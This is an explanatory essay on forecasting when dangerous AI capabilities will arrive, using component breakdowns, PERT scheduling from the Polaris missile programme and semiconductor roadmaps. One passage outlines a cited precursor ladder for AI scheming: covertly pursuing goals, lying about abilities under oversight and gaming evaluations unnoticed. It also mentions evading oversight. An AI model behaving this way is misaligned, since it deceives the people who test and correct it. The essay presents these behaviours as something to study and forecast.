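# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from the component capabilities they need

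## How a forecast from components works

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because the system acts against its developers' intentions. Examples include breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help and guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon. Companies and governments would like to know when such abilities will arrive. One common way to estimate this, called a component forecast, is to split the ability into the narrower abilities it seems to need, estimate a date for each, and derive a date for the whole. Project engineers, chip makers and intelligence analysts have used this procedure in their own fields since the middle of the twentieth century.

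The whole capability is the harmful ability being forecast, and its components are the narrower abilities it needs. Published definitions of dangerous capabilities often list components. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes nine dangerous capabilities. Its entry for offensive hacking includes finding flaws in systems, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. A forecaster could try to predict separately when AI systems will gain each of these abilities.

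Estimating when AI systems will gain an ability requires a way to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores are easy to collect and plot over time, but they support only a narrow inference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if a system answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test correctly, one can expect a similar score on other questions from that test. The same inference does not extend to real attacks, because they are not drawn from the test.

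Uplift is how much better people do with AI help than without it, so measuring it requires a baseline. For biological and chemical threats, the baseline in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

These measures do not convert into one another. Benchmarks and time horizons produce clear trend lines, but some of the thresholds that worry companies are defined by uplift. A model reaches OpenAI's lower biological threshold, for example, if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark to predict when models will reach that threshold has to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift.

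### What the dates are for

Much of the demand for these forecasts comes from safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers set out which capabilities would require which protections. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these companies check test results against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the underlying promise as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. Some of those protections, such as securing a model against theft by a determined outsider, can take a lot of preparation, so companies need to start work on them before the capability arrives.

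Forecast dates also affect how often developers should test, since a capability expected within months calls for more frequent testing than one expected in years. Governments want advance warning too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes among its open research questions which dangerous capabilities a government will want to control alone, and when developers might produce them. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers for best-effort estimates of when risks would materialise.

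### Routes, components and the integration gap

There may be more than one way to build a whole capability. Call each set of components that together suffice a route. A route is not usable the moment its last component arrives, because someone still has to make the parts work together; the delay is the integration gap. The whole capability then arrives on the earliest date on which any route is complete:

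$$T = \min_{r}\left(\max_{c \in r} t_c + g_r\right)$$

Here $t_c$ is the arrival date of component $c$, and $g_r$ is the integration gap of route $r$. The maximum selects the last component to arrive on each route, and the minimum selects the fastest route.

In a toy case with two routes, each route takes one year of integration after its last component arrives. The first route has components due in 2027, 2028 and 2030, so it is complete in 2031. The second has components due in 2028 and 2029, so it is complete in 2030. The forecast is the earlier of the two completion dates, 2030.

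Most of the inputs do not affect the forecast date, which depends on the component due in 2029 and the year of integration after it. The date would stay the same if the component due in 2030 never arrived, or if the second route's 2028 component slipped by a year. If the 2029 component slipped to 2031, the first route would become the faster one, and the date would move only to 2031.

Under this formula, leaving a needed component off a route tends to make the forecast date too early. Overlooking a whole route tends to make it too late, which is the worse mistake for anyone relying on the forecast as a warning. Without the second route, the toy forecast would be 2031.

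A component that every route needs is a prerequisite, and its date is the earliest the whole capability could arrive. The toy case has no prerequisite, but it does have a lead time, which is the time between the first sign of a component and the arrival of the whole capability. The first component appears in 2027, which gives a lead time of three years, but it belongs to the slower route. On the faster route, the first sign comes in 2028, which gives a lead time of two years.

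Real dates are uncertain, so taking the latest expected date on a route gives a forecast that is too early, an error project schedulers call merge bias. When there are several routes, taking the earliest of their expected dates gives a forecast that is too late. Arrival is also rarely a yes-or-no event, so engineers grade it on scales such as the nine technology readiness levels.

### Precursory capabilities

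Pistillo and Stix (2024) give the most developed account of components for AI in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They call these components precursory capabilities and define them strictly as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to describe how accidents could unfold. In Pistillo and Stix's example, a burglar needs locksmithing to empty a vault. Locksmithing in turn requires skill with tools, hand-eye coordination and knowledge of locks, and before any of that the burglar has to be able to see or feel the vault.

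Pistillo and Stix then arrange the skills in zones by how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Hand-eye coordination is far from the line because many harmless activities require it, and locksmithing is closer.

Their worked example for AI is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The zone farthest from the red line contains the abilities to reason about oneself and to achieve goals. The next abilities, in order, are reasoning about how others can affect the system, reasoning about pursuing its goals covertly, and recognizing that discovery would make success less likely. The zones after that cover actually achieving goals covertly and lying about one's abilities, first under ordinary conditions and then under strong oversight. The final zone is gaming evaluations unnoticed.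 The links are supposed to be causal. For example, a system cannot reason about the need to undermine oversight if it cannot first reason about how others can affect it. Pistillo and Stix offer the list as an illustration and do not claim it is complete.

This gives a forecaster the order of the zones but not the time between them, and two neighbouring zones might be a month or ten years apart. "Impossible without", the condition that defines a prerequisite in the formula, is also very strong. Locksmithing, for example, is not a prerequisite for a burglary if the burglar can bribe the guard instead. Shevlane and colleagues had already noted that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, so even a skill that the crime does require may never show up in tests of the model.

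Pistillo later proposed to standardise the lists, since companies had divided up the same ability differently. For autonomy, the capacity to operate without human direction, the breakdowns Pistillo and Stix collected had eight items at Anthropic, seven at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would build a preliminary consensus, and standards organisations such as ISO or the US agency NIST would turn it into an official taxonomy that company policies and laws could cite. Pistillo suggests the taxonomy could double as a "best-guess forecasting tool". It would make test results easier to compare between companies, but a forecast depends on the listed skills being necessary, and agreement among the people drafting a standard is weak evidence of that.

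### How companies use early signs

The frameworks of the three leading US developers are based mainly on levels, meaning degrees of the same ability, and only partly on components.

Google comes closest to reasoning in terms of routes. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines each critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to do so. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how near a model is to a level. It also sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The April 2026 version adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

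OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. AI self-improvement reaches the Critical level if either of two signs appears. The "leading" sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The "lagging" sign is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anyone watching for the lagging sign could observe it only after the whole capability had been in use for months.

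Anthropic has moved away from fixed early signs. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it writes that it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For automated AI research, it says only that adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure "may be sensible". Instead of a fixed list, it commits to Risk Reports every three to six months that make its case using all the available evidence.

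All three companies use early signs of a dangerous capability as an alarm, which requires fewer assumptions than predicting when the capability will arrive.

### Four conditions

For a component forecast to give the right date, the following have to hold:

1. The components are necessary.
2. Together they suffice.
3. Forecasters can measure each one.
4. The components appear early enough before the whole.

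*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists seven assumptions behind forecasting from precursors, and the first, third and fourth conditions are close to items on that list. The second condition follows from the formula. Forecasting a date requires it, but an alarm can work without it, just as a fire alarm can work without detecting everything a fire requires.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are fairly safe to assume. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Beyond cases like that, they see no good method for establishing that one capability is necessary for another. Establishing that a set of components is sufficient is no easier, because a model that is only partly competent at several of them might pick up the rest from information it receives during the task. It could then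 have the dangerous capability before it is fully competent at every component.

Measurement of a component can fail because the test task is a poor stand-in for it, or because the testers don't get the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of the second problem. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A forecaster who relied on the first result would have expected this component to arrive much later than it did.

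Karnofsky proposes a partial remedy. Evaluators first describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. They then design tests that are easier to run and are arguably prerequisites for passing the limit eval. Failing one of these easier tests is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has it, so the method gives reassurance while models are weak and loses its value as they improve. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026).

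Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot currently justify several of these assumptions rigorously. They require rigor because they are asking whether test results can support a claim that a system is safe. A forecaster can use probabilities, and Karnofsky argues that companies already scaling up their models should make educated guesses and refine them rather than wait for certainty. Both positions seem reasonable for their purposes. Still, a probability needs a track record to support it, and Barnett and Thiergart found none in 2024.

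### Two ways the warning can fail

The fourth condition gets the closest attention in Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, which pictures two failures.

Tests can miss a precursor until it is too late if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests. Suppose the gap is four months, tests come every six months, and the precursor appears at a random moment between tests. The chance of a test catching it before the dangerous capability arrives is then four in six, assuming the test always detects the precursor when it is present. Safeguards also take time to build, so to guarantee protection, the gap has to be at least as long as the testing interval plus the time the safeguards need.

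Nobody knows how to predict the gap. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. In the same review it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which also meant that a dangerous capability could go undetected for longer. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress suggests that its buffer is no longer adequate, but this helps only if its staff can tell how large the buffer is.

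In the other failure, the dangerous capability appears at the same time as its supposed precursors, perhaps because a single underlying improvement produces both, or it appears without them. More frequent testing does not help. Testers might still catch a capability for misuse in the finished model before release, but that would be too late for a system that could do damage during its own training or internal use.

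A recent case at OpenAI shows how short the notice can be. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Earlier models had already reached the lower High level, but the August notice concerned the same ability in the same model. The 25 days between the two announcements were the time OpenAI took to become sure, and Astra may well have had the ability already in August.

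The alarm led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing both Astra and a separate security incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

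## Critical-path scheduling and the Polaris missile

The rule that a whole can't be finished until its last component is ready comes from project scheduling, where two teams put it in its standard form in 1957 and 1958. James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed the critical path method, which finds the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. The US Navy's Special Projects Office developed the program evaluation and review technique (PERT), which does the same for projects whose task lengths are uncertain. The Navy wanted it for Polaris, a ballistic missile that could be launched from a submerged submarine.

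Nobody had built a missile like Polaris before, so the planners had few past schedules to learn from. They had a room full of milestone charts, whose faults they listed in the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). Many milestones used words like "test" or "evaluate", so the office and its contractors could disagree about whether a milestone had been reached. The charts also summed up whole subsystems as in "good shape", which could hide a small slip that would later delay something important. The office had no chart showing which tasks had to be finished before others could start.

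### From a task list to a date

Both methods start with such a map, a network of tasks joined by events. An event is the moment when one set of tasks is complete and the next can start. The Navy expected to need more than 5,000 events for Polaris, but six invented tasks are enough to show the calculation.

PERT planners asked the engineers responsible for each task for three durations: an optimistic one ($a$), the most likely one ($m$) and a pessimistic one ($b$). They turned these into an expected duration and a standard deviation, which measures the spread around it:

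$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{b - a}{6}$$

| Task | Follows | $a$, $m$, $b$ (months) | Expected duration | Earliest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design motor | – | 4, 5, 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B. Design guidance | – | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C. Build and test motor | A | 6, 9, 18 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| D. Build and test guidance | B | 8, 10, 18 | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| E. Assemble missile | C, D | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
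| F. Flight tests | E | 3, 4, 11 | 5 | 24 | 0 |

The forward pass works through the network from the start to find the earliest each task can finish. Assembly needs both the guidance system, due in month 15, and the motor, due in month 16, so it starts in month 16, and the flight tests end in month 24. A backward pass from month 24 finds the latest each task can finish without delaying the project. The gap between a task's earliest and latest finish is its slack. The guidance tasks share one month of slack. The other four tasks have none, so they form the critical path.

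A planner who used only the likely durations would have promised the missile in month 21. The Navy team had noticed that engineers' likely times were often closer to the optimistic figure than to the pessimistic one, and the formula for $\mu$ corrects for this. The team chose the probability curve behind the size of that correction by intuition "because empirical evidence is lacking", and planned to revisit the weights once it had actual durations to compare.

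The pessimistic figure was supposed to be a duration that only about one task in a hundred would exceed, leaving aside "acts of God". These included wrecks, unusual strikes, and the failure of a research project that all the experts had expected to succeed.

### Merge bias

PERT's forward pass has a built-in error wherever paths meet. In the example, assembly is due to start in month 16. If path times are normally distributed, the motor has a 50% chance of being ready by then and the guidance system a 72% chance. The chance that both are ready is only 36%.

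Charles Clark, a co-author of a 1959 paper that presented PERT, published the formula for the average size of the delay. As Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, showed, the expected value of the later of two normally distributed dates can be worked out exactly. For independent dates it is

$$E[\max] = \mu_1\Phi(\delta) + \mu_2\Phi(-\delta) + \alpha\varphi(\delta), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}, \quad \delta = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\alpha}$$

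where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of falling below a given value. For the motor and the guidance system, this gives an expected start in month 16.7. The guidance system, despite its slack, arrives last 37% of the time.

The more components a project needs, the less likely they are all to be ready by a given date. If three independent components are each 80% likely to be ready by then, the probability that all three are ready is $0.8^3$, or 51%. With ten such components, it is 11%.

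The same thing happens to expected dates. Suppose the arrival dates of $n$ components are independent and normally distributed, with the same expected date and standard deviation $\sigma$. The last component arrives on average $\sigma e_n$ after that expected date, where $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $e_n$ is 0.56 for two components, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. With ten components and a standard deviation of two years, the last one arrives about 3.1 years late on average, even though every forecast was unbiased.

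Correlation between the components reduces the delay. Write each arrival date as

$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two components, $Z$ is a shared influence such as funding, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck specific to one component. The shared part moves every date by the same amount, so it can't make one component later than another. Only the specific part produces merge bias, and the average delay shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_n$. At a correlation of 0.75 the square root is one half, so the ten components finish about 1.5 years late. But the date of the last component is now harder to predict: its standard deviation rises from 1.2 years to 1.8.

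With alternative routes, the error is in the opposite direction. The Navy team noted that when several alternatives run in parallel, a planner should use the shortest time instead of the longest. If ten independent routes share an expected date, again with a standard deviation of two years, the first arrives on average about 3.1 years before that date. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of being complete by some date, there is a 49% chance that at least one will be.

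A forecast with several routes, each with several components, contains both errors. In a simple example, each route needs three components, integration time is ignored, and all the components are independent, with the same expected date and a two-year spread. The median arrival date for the whole is then about half a year after the shared date with three routes, and about half a year before it with ten. So a forecaster who knows only that the dates are uncertain can't tell whether to move the forecast earlier or later.

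### How large the error is in practice

PERT's designers knew about merge bias from the start. In an appendix to their 1958 report, they calculated that two parallel tasks, each expected to take twelve months with a standard deviation of one month, would together take about twelve and a half months. They guessed very roughly that their dates might be a couple of months too early. They kept the simple method because a better one would have strained their computer, and because a single critical path made it convenient to identify the tasks that mattered.

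MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, made the first careful audit, separating errors in single tasks from errors in the network. According to Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, the 1964 study found that the formulas for a single task could be wrong by 33% for the mean and 17% for the standard deviation in extreme cases, but by less than 5 or 10% in realistic ones. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, showed that merge bias, by contrast, always makes PERT's expected date too early and can be arbitrarily large in some networks.

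Van Slyke's remedy was simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every task, finds the longest path, and repeats this thousands of times. He tried it on a sample network from an Air Force handbook, for which PERT gave an expected duration of 66.0. The simulation gave 67.0, so merge bias was small there. But these runs used PERT's own assumption about how task durations are distributed. When he made every duration between the optimistic and pessimistic figures equally likely, PERT gave 72 and the simulation 77.6. The choice of distribution, for which the Navy had no data, changed the date by more than merging did.

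The same tasks tended to hold up the project whichever curve Van Slyke used. Simulation gives each task a "criticality index", the share of runs in which it lies on the longest path. The results can differ a lot from PERT's. In one small network he constructed, a task off PERT's critical path was on the longest path in 72% of runs, more than any other task.

These results come from models, and there is less evidence from real projects. Klingel (1966), in *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, discusses a real case in which the bias was large enough to persuade a manager that poor chances of finishing on time were very good. The danger was greatest when several parallel paths had similar expected lengths and large variances. A list of AI components whose dates are all "around 2030, give or take a few years" fits that description fairly well, but AI systems'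 abilities tend to improve together, which would reduce the bias.

### What PERT did for Polaris

Polaris was a success, and PERT became famous along with it. Admiral Raborn, who led the programme, and his publicity staff called PERT "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age". According to a history of project management quoted by Laufer and Russell (2014), PERT got almost as much press coverage as the launch when the first Polaris missile flew in 1960, and by 1964 there were nearly 1,000 books and articles about PERT.

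The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people who had worked on the missile for his book *The Polaris System Development* (1972). No contractor executive reviewing the original PERT system said he had used its data, though many thought the Navy's technical officers and engineers had. The officers and engineers denied it and said the programme evaluators had used the data. The evaluators said it was the Navy's representatives at the factories, who also denied it and said it must have been someone else.

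Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris, but that outsiders' belief in it helped the office win money and keep auditors at a distance. Engineers who had opposed PERT stopped resisting it once they realised that the admiral wanted "the facade, not the substance of adoption".

Interviews about work done years earlier are imperfect evidence, but a separate recollection supports them. In Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer (1990), *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, Robert Hamilton describes visiting the Polaris office to see whether the Air Force should copy PERT. Somebody there told him that it was not much help to managers, who already knew their plans and problems, but was exceptionally valuable for presenting the programme to Congress.

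So the success of Polaris is almost no evidence of whether PERT's dates were accurate. The dates would be hard to score anyway, because managers who are warned of a bad outcome can act to prevent it, which makes the forecast useful but wrong. One of the few dates in the 1958 report, calculated in March from preliminary estimates, was late January 1959 for an event in the propulsion system. By the time the report came out in July, the team wrote that this outlook had "undoubtedly changed", because the contractor and the Navy had already taken steps to improve it.

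PERT's defenders mostly claim less than Raborn did, and a schedule could have the benefits they describe even if its dates were poor. Charles Enright, who learned PERT as a planner at the aircraft company Martin, thought one of its great merits was forcing people to think through what depended on what. Hamilton found it most valuable for planning and less valuable for controlling work under way. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, accepts Sapolsky's findings but argues that planning techniques also help groups to coordinate and build trust.

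The US government still relies on networks. The *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out ten practices for a reliable schedule. As listed by the consultancy Humphreys & Associates, they begin with capturing all activities and include confirming that the critical path is valid, updating the schedule with actual progress, and conducting a schedule risk analysis, which usually means a simulation of the kind Van Slyke proposed. The guide is for auditors judging a schedule's credibility. It is not a law, but it treats a single calculated finishing date as insufficient.

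### Forecasting a project that someone else runs

The same arithmetic applies to AI. A forecaster can give each component a range of dates, simulate the routes, and record which component most often arrives last on the fastest route. If the result from Van Slyke's handbook network holds for AI, this method will identify the component to watch more reliably than it predicts the date.

A bigger problem is that network models, as Sullivan and Hayya point out, generally assume that planners know every task with certainty. A project manager who discovers a missing task can add it and replan, but an outside forecaster may not notice the omission until the predicted capability fails to appear. The manager also chooses a design, which rules out most alternative routes. Nobody makes that choice for AI development as a whole, so the forecaster has to allow for routes that only one company is pursuing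 or that nobody has thought of yet.

PERT's exclusion of "acts of God", including the failure of promising research, is also unsuitable here. It makes some sense for a navy that will start again if a motor doesn't work, but a forecaster of AI capabilities has to account for such failures. If a needed component might never arrive, its expected date is undefined, so the forecast should give a probability for each year.

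Managers also move people and money to whatever is holding up the rest. AI developers might do the same once a valuable system lacks only one component. That component would then arrive sooner than someone who estimated each component in isolation would predict. I expect the effect to be weaker for abilities that developers don't want, such as skill at evading oversight, though these may come as by-products of abilities they do want.

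The network also needs to include the integration gap. In the example, assembly and flight tests take eight of the 24 months. Such work is easy to underestimate in software, where there is no physical test stand to show what is missing. Enright described a contractor who had taken credit for finished code, then had to redo work because the programs were too slow for the displays once they ran together.

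A PERT network cannot contain loops, because no event can come before itself. Where several tasks needed constant adjustment to one another, the Navy team proposed treating them as one task. AI components may also depend on one another, since a system that writes better code can speed up research on all the others. Merging them would remove the loops, but the forecaster would then have to estimate the date of the merged block directly, which splitting the capability into components was supposed to avoid.

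## The semiconductor roadmaps, 1992 to 2016

Chip making resembles AI development more closely than Polaris did, because competing companies do the work and nobody chooses one design for all of them. Even so, from 1992 the industry published a shared timetable of what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, up to 15 years ahead. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chip makers, organised the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, published in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

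The roadmaps were meant to keep Moore's law going, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half to two years. The doubling comes mostly from manufacturers making everything on the chip smaller. The roadmaps measured size by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest layer of a chip. When the half-pitch shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size, a circuit takes up about half the area, and engineers call the result a new generation, or node.

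### How the roadmap worked

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) drew on 839 volunteer experts in twelve working groups. Just over half came from chip makers, and most of the others from equipment suppliers and research institutes. Eight groups covered chip design, manufacture, testing and packaging. One of the eight covered lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The other four handled matters that affect every step, such as measurement and safety.

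A central committee drew up tables of overall targets, including half-pitch, clock speed and cost, for every year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Each working group then listed what its technology would have to achieve to meet those targets. The groups could tie a requirement to a "driver" row, such as the half-pitch. If the committee later moved the driver forward by a year, the requirements tied to it moved with it unless somebody objected.

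Unlike the Navy's planners, who added up tasks to find a finishing date, the ITRS committee started with a date, based largely on past trends, and worked back to the components. The committee also had a commercial motive to maintain the industry's historical pace, and it used ambitious overall targets to counter the working groups' tendency to be cautious about their own fields.

The colour of each requirement showed whether manufacturers knew how to meet it. White meant that they had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that they knew of none. The editors called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". They warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat a number as certain just because it was in the table. They thought some red values would never be reached, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end.

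The ITRS counted a technology as having arrived when one company was shipping 10,000 chips a month and a second company had followed within three months. The milestones on the Polaris charts were much less exact. Early versions of the manufacturing tools typically reached factories two years before volume production, and improved versions one year before. The forecast dates therefore included an integration gap between the first tools and volume production.

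### One requirement in three editions

Supply voltage shows how a requirement could change between editions. It matters because of its effect on power. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

$$P \approx a\,C\,V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the total electrical capacitance of its circuits, $a$ the share that switches in each clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Halving the voltage cuts this power to a quarter, so anyone who planned to run more transistors at higher speeds was counting on lower voltages.

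In 1999 the lowest target was 0.3 volts by 2014. Two years later, the committee relaxed it to 0.4 volts by 2016. It expected the voltage of fast processors to fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.5 in 2013. But ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* (2013) gave a voltage of 0.86 for fast chips in 2013 and projected 0.64 for 2028. Voltage in 2013 was therefore above the level forecast for 2007, and the new projections, which ended in 2028, did not reach the levels once expected by 2016.

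The physical difficulty was leakage. Transistors designed to switch at a lower voltage tend to let more current through when they are off. The 2001 working groups reported that leakage in low-power devices was growing tenfold with each generation.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The 2013 edition lets readers check a whole column of 12-year forecasts. Its voltage and gate length figures were still being calibrated, so small differences in those rows mean little.

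| Quantity | Forecast for 2013 by ITRS in 2001 | Value for 2013 from ITRS in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, memory chips (DRAM) | 32 nm | 28 nm |
| Half-pitch, logic chips | 32 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate length, fast processors | 13 nm | 20 nm |
| Supply voltage, fast processors | 0.5 V | 0.86 V |
| Clock frequency | 19.3 GHz | 5.5 GHz |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 32 gigabits | 4 gigabits |
| Maximum wiring layers | 10 | 13 |
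| Wafers 450 mm across | In volume production | Expected in 2018 |

The half-pitch forecasts were the most accurate. In 2013, memory chips were about a year ahead of schedule. Logic chips had been ahead in 2010, but they stayed at 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for three years and were about two years behind by 2013.

Earlier forecasts of the same quantity had been worse. The 1994 edition assumed a new generation every three years, but the industry moved to a two-year cycle. It reached 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1997, 180 nm in 1999 and 130 nm in 2001. On a three-year cycle from 1995, it would have reached 130 nm in 2004.

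In 2001 the committee nevertheless expected the three-year cycle to return. Extrapolating the recent two-year pace would have given about 16 nm for 2013, much further from the truth than the committee's 32 nm. But the forecasters had made the same assumption in 1994, when it was wrong, and one success in two tries is little evidence of whether they could tell when the pace would change.

A later forecast was also close. In 2013 the committee projected a logic half-pitch of 20 nm for 2019 and 16 nm for 2021. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition* (2020), the successor to ITRS, companies were introducing chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm in 2020.

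The companies themselves called that generation "5 nm". Node names had once matched real dimensions, but in the late 1990s some companies began using the shorter gate length in their names to make their technology sound more advanced. Eventually companies simply made each new name 70% of the previous one. Anyone who scored the roadmap by these names would conclude that the industry had progressed much faster than predicted. AI forecasters face a similar risk if they define a component by a label that developers can apply as they like.

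A forecast of a product can fail even when its main component arrives early. DRAM chips had finer lines than expected, yet each chip held an eighth of the forecast number of bits. The forecasters in 2001 had also assumed a more compact memory cell, which was still a goal in 2013. The lack of that cell explains little of the shortfall, because the older design at 28 nm would be only about 15% larger than the forecast cell. Most of the difference must come from chip size. The forecasters had assumed chips of 239 square millimetres, and manufacturers evidently chose to make much smaller ones.

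### Getting past the red brick wall

The 1999 roadmap warned that a barrier at the 100 nm generation could block further shrinking by 2005. In 2001 the editors changed the date to 2003, because the industry was approaching that generation faster than expected.

One obstacle was the insulating layer under the gate, the part of a transistor that turns it on and off. This layer had to get thinner as transistors shrank, and by 2001 it was less than two nanometres thick. Current leaked through a layer that thin, and making it even thinner would have been impractical for many devices.

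Manufacturers got past this by changing the materials and then the shape of the transistor. In 2003 they introduced strained silicon, whose stretched or compressed crystal lets current flow more easily. In 2007 they adopted a metal gate and replaced the insulator with a "high-κ" material, which has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer that leaks less. In 2011 they moved to the FinFET, a transistor that stands up from the surface like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides.

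The roadmap's contributors had anticipated all three changes in 1998, but they were less accurate about the dates. The 2001 edition of the ITRS suggested that low-power chips might need the new insulator by around 2005 and that FinFETs or similar designs could enter manufacturing by about 2007. The insulator arrived about two years later than suggested, and FinFETs about four years later.

The red cells accurately described what engineers knew in 2001, but they were poor predictors of delay. Multiplying the separate chances of meeting each requirement on time would have made a delay look almost certain. This would have been misleading because engineers could often make up for a failure in one field with work in another. The design working group called this "sharing of red bricks", meaning that a problem one group could not solve alone might be solvable, perhaps more cheaply, with help from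 another.

### Two components that came late

Lithography is the clearest case of such a substitution. Manufacturers had repeatedly moved to shorter wavelengths of light to print finer lines. In 2001 they were using or preparing to use 193 nm light, and they planned to move to 157 nm next. The lithography group thought that such light would fall short at the 45 nm generation, due in 2010, and that chip makers would from then on need a new method, such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light or electron beams.

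Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A consortium began investing in it systematically in 1997, but EUV light sources produced only a few watts when factories needed hundreds. In 2013 it was still "the official hope of the industry". The 2001 forecasters thought something like it would be necessary in 2010, but it didn't reach volume production until 2019.

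Meanwhile the industry went well past 45 nm without EUV. Chip makers kept using 193 nm light and exposed the same layer several times with interlaced patterns, which was slower and more expensive. Makers of flash memory, which keeps its data without power, avoided the finest lithography by stacking memory cells on top of one another. In the terms used for AI forecasts, the 2001 edition had treated a new kind of lithography as a prerequisite for 45 nm chips when it was only one route to them. A forecaster who correctly predicted EUV's delay and pushed back the date of 45 nm chips to match would have made the forecast less accurate.

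Wafers are the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Larger wafers yield more chips at a time, and the 2001 committee expected the diameter to grow from 300 mm to 450 mm in 2013. It based this on past increases in size and the need to keep cutting costs, but it admitted that nobody was sure the usual way of growing silicon crystals would work at that size. In 2013 the expected date moved to 2018. By 2020 transistors had continued to get smaller and cheaper without 450 mm wafers, and IEEE was describing the larger wafers as a possible long-term challenge. It also noted that the savings from EUV might weaken the case for them.

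### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it can take per second. In 2001 it was 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion steps a second. The committee projected 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, average growth of about 21% a year. The actual figure in 2013 was 5.5 GHz, and the new edition assumed growth of only 4% a year, which would bring it to 9.9 GHz in 2028.

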